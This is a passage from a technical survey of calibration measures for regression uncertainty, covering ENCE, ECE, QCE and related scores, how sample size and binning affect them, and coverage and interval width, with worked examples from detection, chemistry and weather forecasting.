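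| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% |

Before recalibration, the detector was overconfident in all four outputs, and the scaling factors were between 1.1 and 1.2. Isotonic recalibration did better for position, and scaling did better for size. The isotonic method worked reasonably well even by a measure designed to replace the definition it is based on. The detector's stated uncertainty already rose with its actual errors, so it mostly needed rescaling, which either method can do. Neither method could fix the random standard deviations in the synthetic experiment, because that would have required new information.

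### A constant uncertainty can score zero

Suppose a model gives every case the same standard deviation, equal to the RMSE over the whole test set. Apart from sampling noise, every bin then has equal RMV and RMSE, so the ENCE is zero, a perfect score, even though the stated uncertainty doesn't depend on the inputs.

Levi and colleagues therefore add the coefficient of variation, c_v, which is the standard deviation of the stated standard deviations divided by their mean. It is zero when all the stated uncertainties are the same, and they consider a high value desirable. In the KITTI experiment it was between 0.26 and 0.40. Scaling doesn't change it, because multiplying all the standard deviations by a constant multiplies both their spread and their mean by that constant.

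This coefficient measures how much the stated uncertainty varies, but not whether the variation is useful. In the synthetic experiment, the random standard deviations, which run from 1 to 10, have the same c_v as the true ones, which run from 0.1 to 1. Both are about 0.47. When the noise is constant, the correct c_v is zero, so a high value is the wrong goal.

Combining the two numbers carries these problems into the main score. Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, propose

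LENCE = log(ENCE + 1/c_v)

LENCE is ln(ENCE + 1/c_v), where c_v measures how much a model's stated uncertainties vary, and lower scores are better. On temperature forecasts, an ensemble of ten models scored 1.30 and a single model scored 1.68. The ensemble's ENCE was 1.08 and its c_v was 0.387, so 1/c_v made up 2.58 of the 3.67 inside the logarithm. Because 1/c_v can outweigh ENCE, a model with an ENCE of 0.5 and a c_v of 0.4 would beat one with an ENCE of 0.05 and a c_v of 0.3, despite having ten times the calibration error. If the noise is constant, a perfect model states the same uncertainty for every forecast, so its c_v is zero and its LENCE is infinite.

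A rank correlation between stated variance and squared error is a more direct check of whether the uncertainty is informative. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* uses one alongside ENCE. The correlation depends only on how the cases are ranked, so rescaling the uncertainties does not affect it. Random uncertainties would give a correlation near zero, whatever their c_v.

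### The right error size with the wrong distribution

ENCE and UCE use only the average squared error. Forecasts whose variance matches that average can still have the wrong shape. For example, the Gaussian forecasts with Laplace errors in the previous section have an ENCE of zero, although their 50% intervals are too wide.

Küppers and colleagues encountered this problem with object detectors, whose errors were centred on zero but had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. They used half of each validation set for recalibration and the other half for testing, with 20 bins for each measure. The results for RetinaNet on COCO follow.

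| Recalibration | Average QCE | ENCE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.530 | 553 |
| Isotonic | 0.029 | 0.113 | 105 |
| One scaling factor | 0.167 | 0.072 | 84 |

Recalibration by scaling reduced the ENCE by 86% but made the QCE worse. This is probably because a few very large errors dominate the RMSE, and standard deviations large enough to match it make the intervals too wide for ordinary cases.

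Both results are correct because the measures check different things. Küppers and colleagues recommend isotonic recalibration when the user needs quantiles. For a Kalman filter, a tracking method that takes a mean and a variance as inputs, they recommend methods that keep the forecast Gaussian. They also point out that a model with the right variance at every stated level has the right quantiles too, if its means are unbiased and the outcomes are Gaussian around them.

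### Bias that extra variance conceals

Squared error also mixes bias with random scatter. Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck examine this problem in *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*. They look at the averaged normalized estimation error squared (ANEES), a standard check in tracking and navigation. For a single predicted quantity, ANEES is the average squared standardized error, which should be 1.

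One weakness is cancellation. If one estimate has a squared standardized error of 1/100 and another has 199/100, their average is 1. Another is that a larger stated variance can compensate for bias. If the predicted mean is off by Δ and the true variance is σ², the expected squared error is σ² + Δ². ANEES is therefore 1 whenever the stated variance is

1 + Δ²/σ²

times the true variance. In their example, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, while the forecast has mean 3 and variance 10. ANEES is 1, although the forecast is badly wrong.

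Walker and colleagues argue that binning helps to prevent excess variance from hiding bias. In their simulations, with 40 samples per bin, UCE and ENCE responded slightly better to bias than ANEES. But binning by stated uncertainty can help only if the balance between bias and excess variance differs from bin to bin. If every forecast is 3 too high and has a stated variance of 10 when the true variance is 1, then with enough data RMV and RMSE are both √10 in every bin, so ENCE and UCE are both zero.

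Coverage can reveal a fault this large, because the 50% intervals contain only 19% of outcomes and the 90% intervals contain 99%. But with a bias of 1 and twice the true variance, the figures are 46% and 91%, so QCE would barely rise. Walker and colleagues likewise found that QCE could not identify bias in simulations with shifts of up to 1. The quantile version of ECE detects the fault much better, even though it pools all the cases, because far too many outcomes fall below the predicted median.

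ZVE does not detect bias that shifts all the standardized errors by a constant, because variance is measured around the mean. Checking the mean standardized error in each bin reveals the shift and takes almost no extra work.

When a model predicts several quantities at once, such as a position in two dimensions, its uncertainty includes the correlations between their errors. QCE accounts for these correlations by counting how many outcomes fall inside an ellipse around the predicted mean. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends ENCE to multivariate Gaussians and replaces the bins with continuous densities.

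Walker and colleagues extend UCE instead. In each bin, their generalized UCE (GUCE) compares the average stated covariance matrix with the average matrix of squared errors and error products:

GUCE = Σ (n_b / n) × ‖Σ̄_b − C̄_b‖

Here Σ̄_b is the matrix computed from the observed errors, C̄_b is the average stated covariance matrix, and the double bars denote a matrix norm, which reduces the difference between the two to one number. A normalized version, NGUCE, divides the norm of each bin's difference by the sum of the two matrices' norms, so it lies between 0 and 1.

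One test of these measures used a model with two outputs. The second output had a bias of 1.5 and a stated variance of 3, although the true variance was 1. ANEES stayed close to 1, while GUCE was worse for the model than for the true distribution at every sample size from 10 to 1,000.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GUCE has the same problem with bias. The expected squared error of the second output is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, and all the other entries of the two matrices agree. With unlimited data, GUCE would be only 0.25, and a stated variance of 3.25 for that output would bring it to zero. Walker and colleagues assume unbiased predictions when they derive GUCE, and they advise using several measures together.

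### Groups defined by inputs

Suppose a model gives a standard deviation of 2 °C for every weather station, but the true standard deviation is 1 °C at coastal stations and 2.65 °C at inland ones. With equal numbers of each, the mean squared error is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, so the RMSE is 2 °C and the ENCE is zero. Every case has the same stated uncertainty, so grouping by it cannot separate coastal stations from inland ones.

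*Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) defines consistency as calibration within groups of similar stated uncertainty, and adaptivity as calibration within groups of similar inputs. Neither property ensures the other unless the stated uncertainty always rises or always falls with the input used for grouping. The ENCE formula works with any grouping. With coastal and inland stations as the two bins, the relative gaps are 0.50 and 0.32, and the ENCE is 0.41.

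Levi and colleagues write that their definition captures whether a model can predict the expected error for "each individual example". Pernot disputes this because the calculation has to pool cases, and some models give many cases the same uncertainty. In one dataset Pernot examined, isotonic recalibration had left only 138 distinct uncertainties among 13,885 predictions.

That dataset contains predicted energies for molecules from QM9, a standard collection in chemistry. Its average calibration was good, with a mean squared standardized error of 0.96 and a mean standardized error close to zero. Pernot then sorted the molecules in three ways, each time into 100 bins of equal size. For each bin, he computed the mean squared standardized error with a 95% confidence interval and checked whether the interval contained 1. If the model were calibrated, about 95% of the bins should pass. He also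 checked for bias by testing whether the mean standardized error was compatible with zero.

| Molecules sorted by | Bins with the right error size | Bins without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | 86% | 97% |
| Molecular mass | 60% | 88% |
| Share of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) | 62% | 80% |

Sorting by stated uncertainty shows only a minor problem with no clear pattern, while sorting by mass shows a large one. For molecules lighter than about 120 daltons (atomic mass units), the stated uncertainties were often around 1.4 times too large. A chemist working with light molecules would therefore trust the predictions too little, and an ENCE based on stated uncertainty would barely show the problem. This is one model and one dataset, so the size of the difference may not carry over to others, but the example shows that the weather-station problem occurs in practice.

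Testing by inputs requires choosing which inputs to use. Pernot suggests variables that matter to the user and are only weakly correlated with the errors and the stated uncertainty, so that the test adds something new. When the inputs are images or molecular graphs, simpler properties such as mass can be used instead. The predicted value is another option, but it can be strongly correlated with the errors and create misleading patterns.

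Random groups avoid the need to choose which groups to check, but they are unlikely to isolate a local fault and reveal little about its cause. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) instead searches a classifier's input space for regions of systematic over- or underconfidence, without groups chosen in advance. For regression, *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (2023) shows that without assumptions about the data, estimates of the quantiles at each individual input, rather than over a group, can converge arbitrarily slowly.

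## How do sample size and the number of bins change the score?

A perfectly calibrated model almost never scores exactly zero on ECE or ENCE. The observed frequencies fall a little above or below the correct values by chance, and both measures take absolute values before averaging, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The null value is the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model, which is due to this noise alone. It depends on the size of the test set and, for ENCE, on the number of bins.

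### The null value of ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 100 independent cases. The number of outcomes at or below the predicted median behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. It averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the observed share has a standard deviation of 0.05. The absolute gap between that share and the expected 0.5 averages about 0.04, even though the signed gap averages zero.

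The same reasoning gives the null value for n cases.

1. At level p, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. The share is roughly Gaussian, and the average absolute deviation of a Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
3. Averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, √(p(1 − p)) equals π/8, or about 0.393.

Multiplying these together gives

null value of ECE = √(2/π) × (π/8) / √n ≈ 0.313/√n.

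For large n, the gaps multiplied by √n follow a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (2007) gives the average area between this curve and zero as ¼√(π/2), which is the same 0.313. Its formulas also imply that the score's standard deviation across test sets is about 0.136/√n and that one perfect model in twenty scores above 0.58/√n.

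| Test cases | Average ECE of a perfect model | Score that 1 in 20 perfect models exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The number of levels has little effect on the null value. With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the constant is 0.337 instead of 0.313. Adding levels does not average out the noise, because the same outcomes determine the gaps at every level. The null value is higher if the cases are positively correlated, as temperature errors on consecutive days often are.

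The five invented days in the first section had an ECE of 0.1. A perfect model averages 0.15 with five cases and the same levels, so a score of 0.1 is not evidence of a fault.

Sampling noise can hide a real fault when the test set is small. If a Gaussian model's standard deviations are 5% too small, the central-interval version of ECE is 0.016 with unlimited data. With 100 cases, the faulty model would average about 0.034 and a perfectly calibrated one about 0.031, while each score varies by about 0.014 from one test set to another. With 1,000 cases, the faulty model averages 0.018 and the perfectly calibrated one 0.010, but a test that rejects only scores above 0.018 would still miss the fault about half the time.

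Detecting the same fault takes more data with the quantile version. The two versions have the same null value, because the count of outcomes inside a central interval is as noisy as the count below a quantile at the same level. But the fault contributes only 0.008 to the quantile version, half of what it contributes to the central version. The null value falls to the fault's contribution at about 370 cases for the central version and about 1,500 for the quantile version.

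Chung and colleagues' two networks had ECEs of 0.057 and 0.056 on 100 test points. Noise alone would give about one perfect model in twenty a score that high, so the networks' stated standard deviations are much clearer evidence of their faults than their ECE.

### Squared gaps and the number of levels

The calibration score of Kuleshov and colleagues sums squared gaps, so its null value depends heavily on the number of levels. The expected squared gap at level p is p(1 − p)/n. The average of p(1 − p) over all levels is 1/6, so with m levels the null value is about

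m/(6n).

With 100 test cases, a perfect model averages about 0.017 with nine levels and 0.17 with 99 levels. The model with halved standard deviations scored 0.11 with nine levels and unlimited data. A perfect model could therefore appear worse than a badly overconfident one if they were evaluated with different numbers of levels. Dividing the sum by the number of levels, m, removes this problem, and a perfect model then averages about 1/(6n) with n test cases.

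### The null value of ENCE

ENCE uses the RMSE in each bin, which is noisier than the RMSE over the whole test set because each bin holds fewer cases. Suppose the model is perfect, the errors are Gaussian, and each of B bins holds k = n/B cases.

1. Divide each error by its stated standard deviation and square it. The result has mean 1 and variance 2.
2. The average of k such values has a standard deviation of √(2/k).
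3. Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so the ratio of observed to stated error size has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k).
4. The average absolute deviation is √(2/π) times this, which is 1/√(πk).

Replacing k with n/B gives

null value of ENCE ≈ 0.564 × √(B/n).

Quadrupling the number of bins therefore doubles a perfect model's score. Pernot showed this in the paper that introduced the ZVE, using simulations with 5,000 Gaussian errors and correct standard deviations. ENCE rose in proportion to the square root of the number of bins and reached about 5% with 36 bins, close to the formula's 4.8%.

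In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, Pernot (2024) also tested how the score depends on dataset size. He simulated perfectly calibrated datasets of 2,000 to 16,000 cases (n) and sorted them into 10 to 50 bins (B). The scores closely followed 0.56 × √(B/n), and the spread of the stated uncertainties hardly affected them.

The shape of the error distribution mattered much more. Pernot repeated the simulations with errors from a Student's t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. He kept the variances correct, so the models were still calibrated in the sense that ENCE measures. The null value rose to about 0.004 + 0.779 × √(B/n). For 36 bins and 5,000 cases, that is 7.0%, compared with 4.8% for Gaussian errors.

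The null value of ECE is 0.313/√n for correct predictive distributions of any shape, because they all give uniform PIT values.

### Why large errors are less affected

Noise raises the average absolute gap only when it can change the sign of some gaps. If every bin has a true relative gap of 0.20 and noise moves each gap up or down by about 0.05, almost none of them change sign. The upward and downward errors then cancel in the average, and ENCE stays close to 0.20.

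The next table applies this reasoning to 5,000 cases with Gaussian errors. The relative gaps without noise are 0, 0.048 and 0.20.

| Bins | Perfect model | Standard deviations 5% too large | Standard deviations 25% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.20 |

With four bins, the 5% fault is easy to detect. With 100 bins, the faulty model's score is only 0.007 higher than the perfect model's, which could easily be chance. A perfect model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√n, or 0.006 here, regardless of the number of bins.

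Subtracting the null value does not correct the score. With 36 bins, subtraction would leave 0.014 for the model with the 5% fault, less than a third of the true gap. For the model with the 25% fault, the raw score was right, so subtraction would introduce an error.

The effect also distorts comparisons of scores from before and after recalibration. The score before recalibration is often large and nearly free of noise, but much of the score afterward may be noise. The comparison then understates the improvement and doesn't reliably measure the remaining error.

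### Three chemistry and materials datasets

Pernot checked the square-root rule on three datasets of predictions from published models. One contained the QM9 molecular energies from the previous section. The other two, Diffusion and Perovskite, contained materials properties predicted by random forests, which average many decision trees. Pernot computed ENCE for many numbers of bins, plotted it against √B and fitted a straight line. The intercept estimates the score at zero bins, where the noise term disappears.

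The last two columns of the table use his fitted lines to give the score at two numbers of bins.

| Dataset | Cases | Intercept | Slope | ENCE with 25 bins | ENCE with 64 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 13,885 | 0.019 | 0.0064 | 0.051 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion | 2,040 | 0.06 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Perovskite | 3,836 | 0.071 | 0.0149 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

All three intercepts were significantly above zero, so some miscalibration remained after recalibration. For QM9, the remaining miscalibration was about 2%. The researchers who made the QM9 predictions had reported about 5% with 15 bins and considered that low. ZVE, for which a perfect score is 1, also showed remaining miscalibration, with intercepts of 1.027 for QM9 and 1.11 for the other two.

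Before recalibration, the Diffusion model had an ENCE of about 30% and the Perovskite model about 25%. Their ZVE hardly changed as bins were added, up to roughly 16 to 36 bins, and then began to rise. Pernot considered 15 bins reasonable for these uncalibrated models because the score changes less with the number of bins in that range. Using 15 bins gives a misleading score once recalibration has removed most of the error.

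Gaussian errors would give slopes of 0.0048 for QM9, 0.0125 for Diffusion and 0.0091 for Perovskite. The Diffusion slope agrees with its Gaussian value, but the other two are steeper. Heavy tails are a likely reason, since Pernot's later study found them in the standardized errors of both datasets.

### Is there a right number of bins?

Conventions for the number of bins differ widely. Pernot found that papers reporting ENCE typically used 10 to 15 bins, although some used many more. Another convention is to use the square root of the number of cases. Valdenegro-Toro gives this as a heuristic for classifiers' calibration plots but notes that no number is best. For a squared calibration error, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases.

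These rules lead to very different null values. For 5,000 cases, the square root gives 71 bins and a null ENCE of 6.7%, while the cube root itself gives 17 bins and a null ENCE of 3.3%.

Any rule for choosing the number of bins must at least ensure that the number of cases per bin grows with the dataset. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* shows that the bias of the squared error becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. In a related result for classifiers, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that if the bins become ever narrower while the number of cases in each stays bounded, a perfect classifier's expected error never falls below a fixed positive number, which they call a "noise floor".

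Using very few bins causes the opposite problem, because overconfident and underconfident cases can cancel within a bin. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyzes this trade-off for forecasts of continuous outcomes. He sorts the PIT values into N equally wide bins and adds up the absolute differences between each bin's share of the cases and 1/N. He also calls this sum ECE, but it measures how far the PIT histogram is from flat, not the area between two cumulative curves.

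In his example, the density of the PIT values oscillates 50 times between 0.8 and 1.2 as the PIT value goes from 0 to 1. The true histogram error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers exactly one full oscillation, so the measured error would be zero apart from noise. With thousands of bins, each bin would contain only one or two cases, and noise would hide the pattern.

Kipnis derives the largest number of bins that still allows reliable detection. Let ε be the histogram error to detect, and let R be the highest acceptable sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The limit is

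N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down,

where z is the standard Gaussian quantile at level 1 − R/2. For 5,000 cases, an error of 0.127 and R = 0.1, the limit is 303 bins.

This limit applies to a test statistic related to chi-squared, which allows for the noise expected in each bin. The raw histogram error makes no such allowance, so following the limit does not make it interpretable. With 303 bins, a perfect model would have an average raw histogram error of about 0.20, which is more than the true error of the faulty model.

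The usual regression ECE barely detects this fault because the oscillations almost cancel in the cumulative curve. With unlimited data, the faulty model's ECE would be only 0.0004, about a tenth of the null value for 5,000 cases. The pattern is artificial, however. Common faults such as bias or the wrong spread change the PIT histogram over much wider ranges, so there is little reason to use hundreds of bins when looking for them.

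### Equal-size and equal-width bins

UCE uses equal-width bins, some of which can be almost empty, whereas ENCE's bins all hold the same number of cases. Suppose 910 of 1,000 cases fall in one bin and ten fall in each of nine others. If every bin counts equally, a perfectly calibrated model's average relative gap is about 0.16, compared with 0.056 for ten bins of 100 cases. Weighting each bin by its share of the cases reduces the gap to about 0.033, because the largest bin then gets 91% of the weight. That weighting also makes miscalibration hard to notice if it occurs only in the sparse bins.

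These problems appeared earlier in research on classifiers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, ranked recalibration methods for an image classifier using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings at different numbers of bins was 0.59 when the bins were equal in size but only 0.37 when they were equal in width. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that calibration error can be estimated efficiently with equal-size bins, but not with some other binning schemes. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, describe an experiment by Gruber and Buettner in which a perfectly calibrated classifier could score worse than a mediocre one when data were scarce.

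Equal-size bins cause a problem when many cases share the same stated uncertainty. This often happens after isotonic recalibration of variances, which fits a rising step function from the stated variance to the observed squared error and so gives every case on the same step the same new variance.

In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, Pernot (2023) examined tied uncertainties in the QM9 predictions. Of the 13,885 cases, 13,798 shared just 51 uncertainty values, and the largest tied group had about 1,500 cases. Sorting by uncertainty does not determine the order within a tied group, so when a bin boundary falls inside one, which errors go into which bin can depend on the order of the data file.

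As an extreme test, Pernot first sorted cases with tied uncertainties by the size of their errors. With 50 bins, ENCE rose from 0.063 to 0.33, although no prediction or uncertainty had changed. With 15 bins, it rose from 0.05 to 0.13. Random reordering had a much smaller effect. Over 250 random orders, ENCE with 50 bins averaged 0.064, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

Even these small changes could reverse the result of a calibration test. In the original order, the intercepts of both ENCE and ZVE indicated miscalibration. After random reordering, the model passed the ENCE test in about 8% of cases and the ZVE test in about 34%. Pernot recommends centered isotonic regression, a variant that avoids the ties, and asks researchers to report how much reordering changes their results. Shuffling the data several times takes little work and should be routine when there are many ties.

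### Fixed bins, extrapolation and simulated null values

Pernot advises comparing models only on datasets of the same size and with the same bins. This prevents a model from appearing better just because its evaluation used fewer bins, but it doesn't show whether any model is calibrated. Even with the same bins, models can have different null values if their error distributions have different shapes.

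Extrapolating to zero bins, as in the three datasets above, gives a test of calibration that does not assume a shape for the error distribution. If the 95% confidence interval of the intercept excludes zero, the test rejects calibration. Pernot leaves small numbers of bins out of the fit, where the points often depart from the line, and recommends at least 30 cases per bin. In the 2024 study, he applied a version of the test based on standardized errors to nine published datasets whose uncertainties were supposed to be calibrated, and all nine failed.

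The intercept is a less reliable estimate of the error's size. In the table of simulated faults, the model with standard deviations 5% too large scored 0.062 with 36 bins and 0.087 with 100. A line through these points has an intercept of about 0.024, half the true gap. Because the points come from the same test cases, they are not independent, and an ordinary regression interval may be too narrow.

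Simulation gives a null value, the average ENCE expected under perfect calibration, for the dataset and bins in use. The evaluator keeps the stated uncertainties, draws artificial errors whose spread matches them, computes ENCE, and averages the result over thousands of repeats. Choosing the shape of the artificial error distribution is difficult.

For one of the nine datasets, the result of the calibration test depended on the assumed error distribution. A second model for the Diffusion data had an ENCE of 0.097 with 20 bins. Pernot obtained a null value of 0.058 with Gaussian errors, which led him to reject calibration, and 0.083 with errors from the t-distribution, which led him to accept it. The rejection is more credible because the model's standardized errors were close to Gaussian. Pernot concludes that simulated null values for ENCE are unreliable when the shape of the error distribution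 is unknown, and recommends trying at least two shapes.

If the model predicts a full distribution, the evaluator can draw the artificial errors from it. The simulation then tests the whole distribution, including its shape, so a rejection could mean that the tails are wrong even though the variances are right.

### Confidence intervals and debiased estimates

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might vary with a different test set. The evaluator draws cases from the test set with replacement, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. Pernot uses such intervals to compare an observed ENCE with its simulated null value. He prefers them to the spread of the simulated scores, which depends strongly on the shape chosen for the error distribution.

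Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap confidence intervals for classifiers contain the true calibration error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. This happens partly because each resample adds new noise to a score that noise has already raised. Centring the interval on the raw score doesn't solve this.

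Sun and colleagues instead start from a debiased estimate, which removes the expected contribution of noise. Their interval accounts for the estimate behaving differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a calibrated classifier. *T-Cal* (2022) uses a similar estimate to test whether classifiers are calibrated, but its best number of bins depends on how smoothly the miscalibration varies, which is usually unknown.

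For regression, debiasing is easy when the measure uses squared gaps between levels and observed shares. An unbiased estimate of the true squared gap at level p is

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Suppose 85 of 100 outcomes are at or below their 90% quantiles. The raw squared gap is 0.0025, and subtracting the noise term of 0.0013 gives a corrected value of 0.0012. The corrected value can be negative, and setting negative values to zero would bring back some of the bias. No equally simple correction exists for absolute gaps, because the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero.

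### Measures without bins

Fitting a smooth curve can replace the bins. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a second model to predict how often a classifier is right from the probabilities it gives, then measures calibration error on separate data. For the absolute version of the error, bias arises only where the second model predicts a frequency above the stated probability when the true frequency is below it, or the reverse. The result therefore depends on how well the second model fits instead of on the bins.

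Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both choices by using cumulative differences. They sort a classifier's predictions by stated probability and keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and probabilities. A calibrated classifier produces a nearly flat curve, and a steep stretch shows where the probabilities are wrong. The curve's largest distance from zero and its total range measure overall miscalibration. Both shrink to zero for a calibrated classifier as the data grow, and neither has a setting to adjust.

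The same idea could work for regression. The evaluator would sort the cases by stated standard deviation and keep a running total of the squared standardized errors, subtracting 1 from each. This would check the same property as ENCE but wouldn't need bins. Tied uncertainties would still leave the order ambiguous, and heavy tails would still make the curve noisier.

Regression ECE is a cumulative measure, so standard tests of uniformity can be used. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap, which averages about 0.87/√n for a perfect model and exceeds 1.36/√n about 5% of the time. If the cases are independent and the forecasts continuous, neither this test nor the Cramér–von Mises test requires bins or an assumption about the shape of the errors.

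A test result should be reported with the score, not instead of it. With 100 cases, a model can pass even if its intervals are clearly too narrow. With a million cases, the null value of ECE is 0.0003, so a test can reject a model whose faults are too small to matter to its users.

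## What do coverage and interval width add?

ECE averages the gaps at many levels and doesn't measure how wide the forecasts are. Many papers therefore also report coverage and mean interval width at a single level, such as 90%.

### Coverage and mean width

Let the interval for case i run from L_i to U_i, and let y_i be the outcome. With n test cases,

coverage = (number of cases with L_i ≤ y_i ≤ U_i) / n

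mean width = (1/n) × Σ (U_i − L_i)

In the first section's invented example, four of the five daily temperatures were inside their 90% intervals, so coverage is 80%. The mean interval width is 6.25 °C.

Abbreviations for interval width differ between papers. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses PICP for coverage and MPIW for mean width. Cui and colleagues use MPIW for maximum width and EPIW for mean width.

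Mean width is in the units of the outcome, which helps a user judge whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful. Comparing datasets with different units requires normalizing the width. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) divides mean width by the range of the outcome. If temperatures run from −10 to 30 °C, a mean width of 6.25 °C becomes 0.16. The range depends on only two outcomes, so one extreme reading can make every model look sharper. Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcomes is usually less sensitive to such readings.

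According to the same paper, either number alone is easy to game, because very wide intervals give high coverage and very narrow ones give a low mean width. Cui and colleagues' forecasts of air pollution in Beijing show why both are needed. One of their baselines, a jointly trained ensemble, had the narrowest intervals of the six methods they compared on width, averaging 71.9 against 87.8 for their own method. But the ensemble's mean coverage gap (ECPE) was 0.080, eight times that of their method.

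Interval width is one of several measures of sharpness. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, also mention the standard deviation of the predictive distribution. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) adapts the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to quantify how unevenly a forecast spreads its probability.

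### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They conjecture that this is equivalent to issuing the ideal forecast, which they call the sharpness principle. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) reports that Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 for auto-calibrated forecasts. Tsyplakov also doubted its practical use, because it applies only when auto-calibration is perfect.

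Among auto-calibrated forecasters, better information leads to narrower intervals. Pohle extends the simulation from the first section, in which μ is the mean of each round's outcome. Some of the added forecasters see μ only through noise, and one reverses the sign of μ. The table gives the coverage and width calculated from the Gaussian formulas for a noise variance of 0.5.

| What the forecaster does | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width |
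|---|---|---|
| Sees μ exactly | 90% | 3.29 |
| Sees μ with noise and allows for the noise | 90% | 3.80 |
| Ignores μ | 90% | 4.65 |
| Sees μ with noise but treats it as exact | 82% | 3.29 |
| Sees μ but reverses its sign | 54% | 3.29 |

The first three forecasters are auto-calibrated, so the widths of their intervals reflect how much information each one uses. The last two produce intervals as wide as the ideal forecaster's, and only their coverage shows that they are miscalibrated.

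Average calibration is too weak a condition for the principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. Suppose outcomes have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on unsettled days and 0.25 on calm days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. The ideal 90% intervals average 2.06 wide. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that are too narrow on unsettled days and too wide on calm ones, but whose pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, so their ECE is zero. Their 90% intervals average only 1.96 wide, which makes them sharper than the ideal forecasts.

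### Four forecasters with the same PIT histogram

The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues had two more forecasters besides the ideal and climatological ones. Both see μ but randomly distort their forecasts.

- The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1. One has mean μ, and the other has mean μ + 1 or μ − 1, depending on the toss of a coin.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who proposed it, passes the task to one of three students at random. The first student's mean is 0.5 too high, the second's is 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

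The next table gives the results over 10,000 rounds. The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are proper scoring rules, and lower values are better for both.

| Forecaster | Coverage, 50% | Coverage, 90% | Width, 50% | Width, 90% | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
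| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat. The unfocused forecaster's distribution produces too many low PIT values when it is shifted upward and too many high ones when it is shifted downward, and these errors cancel exactly over many rounds. The errors of Hamill's three students cancel almost completely. Even with unlimited data, the share of outcomes below any predicted quantile would differ from its nominal level by at most 0.0032, so the ECE would be no larger than the noise expected from 10,000 cases.

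Coverage cannot rank these forecasters either. The coverage of the unfocused forecaster's 50% intervals was closer to 50% than that of the ideal forecaster's, but only by chance.

ECE and coverage depend only on the PIT values. A PIT value gives the outcome's position within its predictive distribution, but not how wide that distribution was. If two models both have uniform PIT values, no metric computed from the pooled values can distinguish them. Interval width is computed from the forecasts themselves, and here it ranks the forecasters in the same order as both scoring rules. The climatological forecaster's 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

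A mean interval width of 3.62 does not show that Hamill's students are biased. It indicates poor forecasting only if another forecaster has similar coverage and narrower intervals.

### When widths vary from case to case

In the simulation, three of the four forecasters issue intervals of constant width, so the average width describes their widths fully. The widths of real forecast intervals usually vary more. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting the hourly average wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. Each method made 5,136 forecasts, two hours ahead, between May and November 2003.

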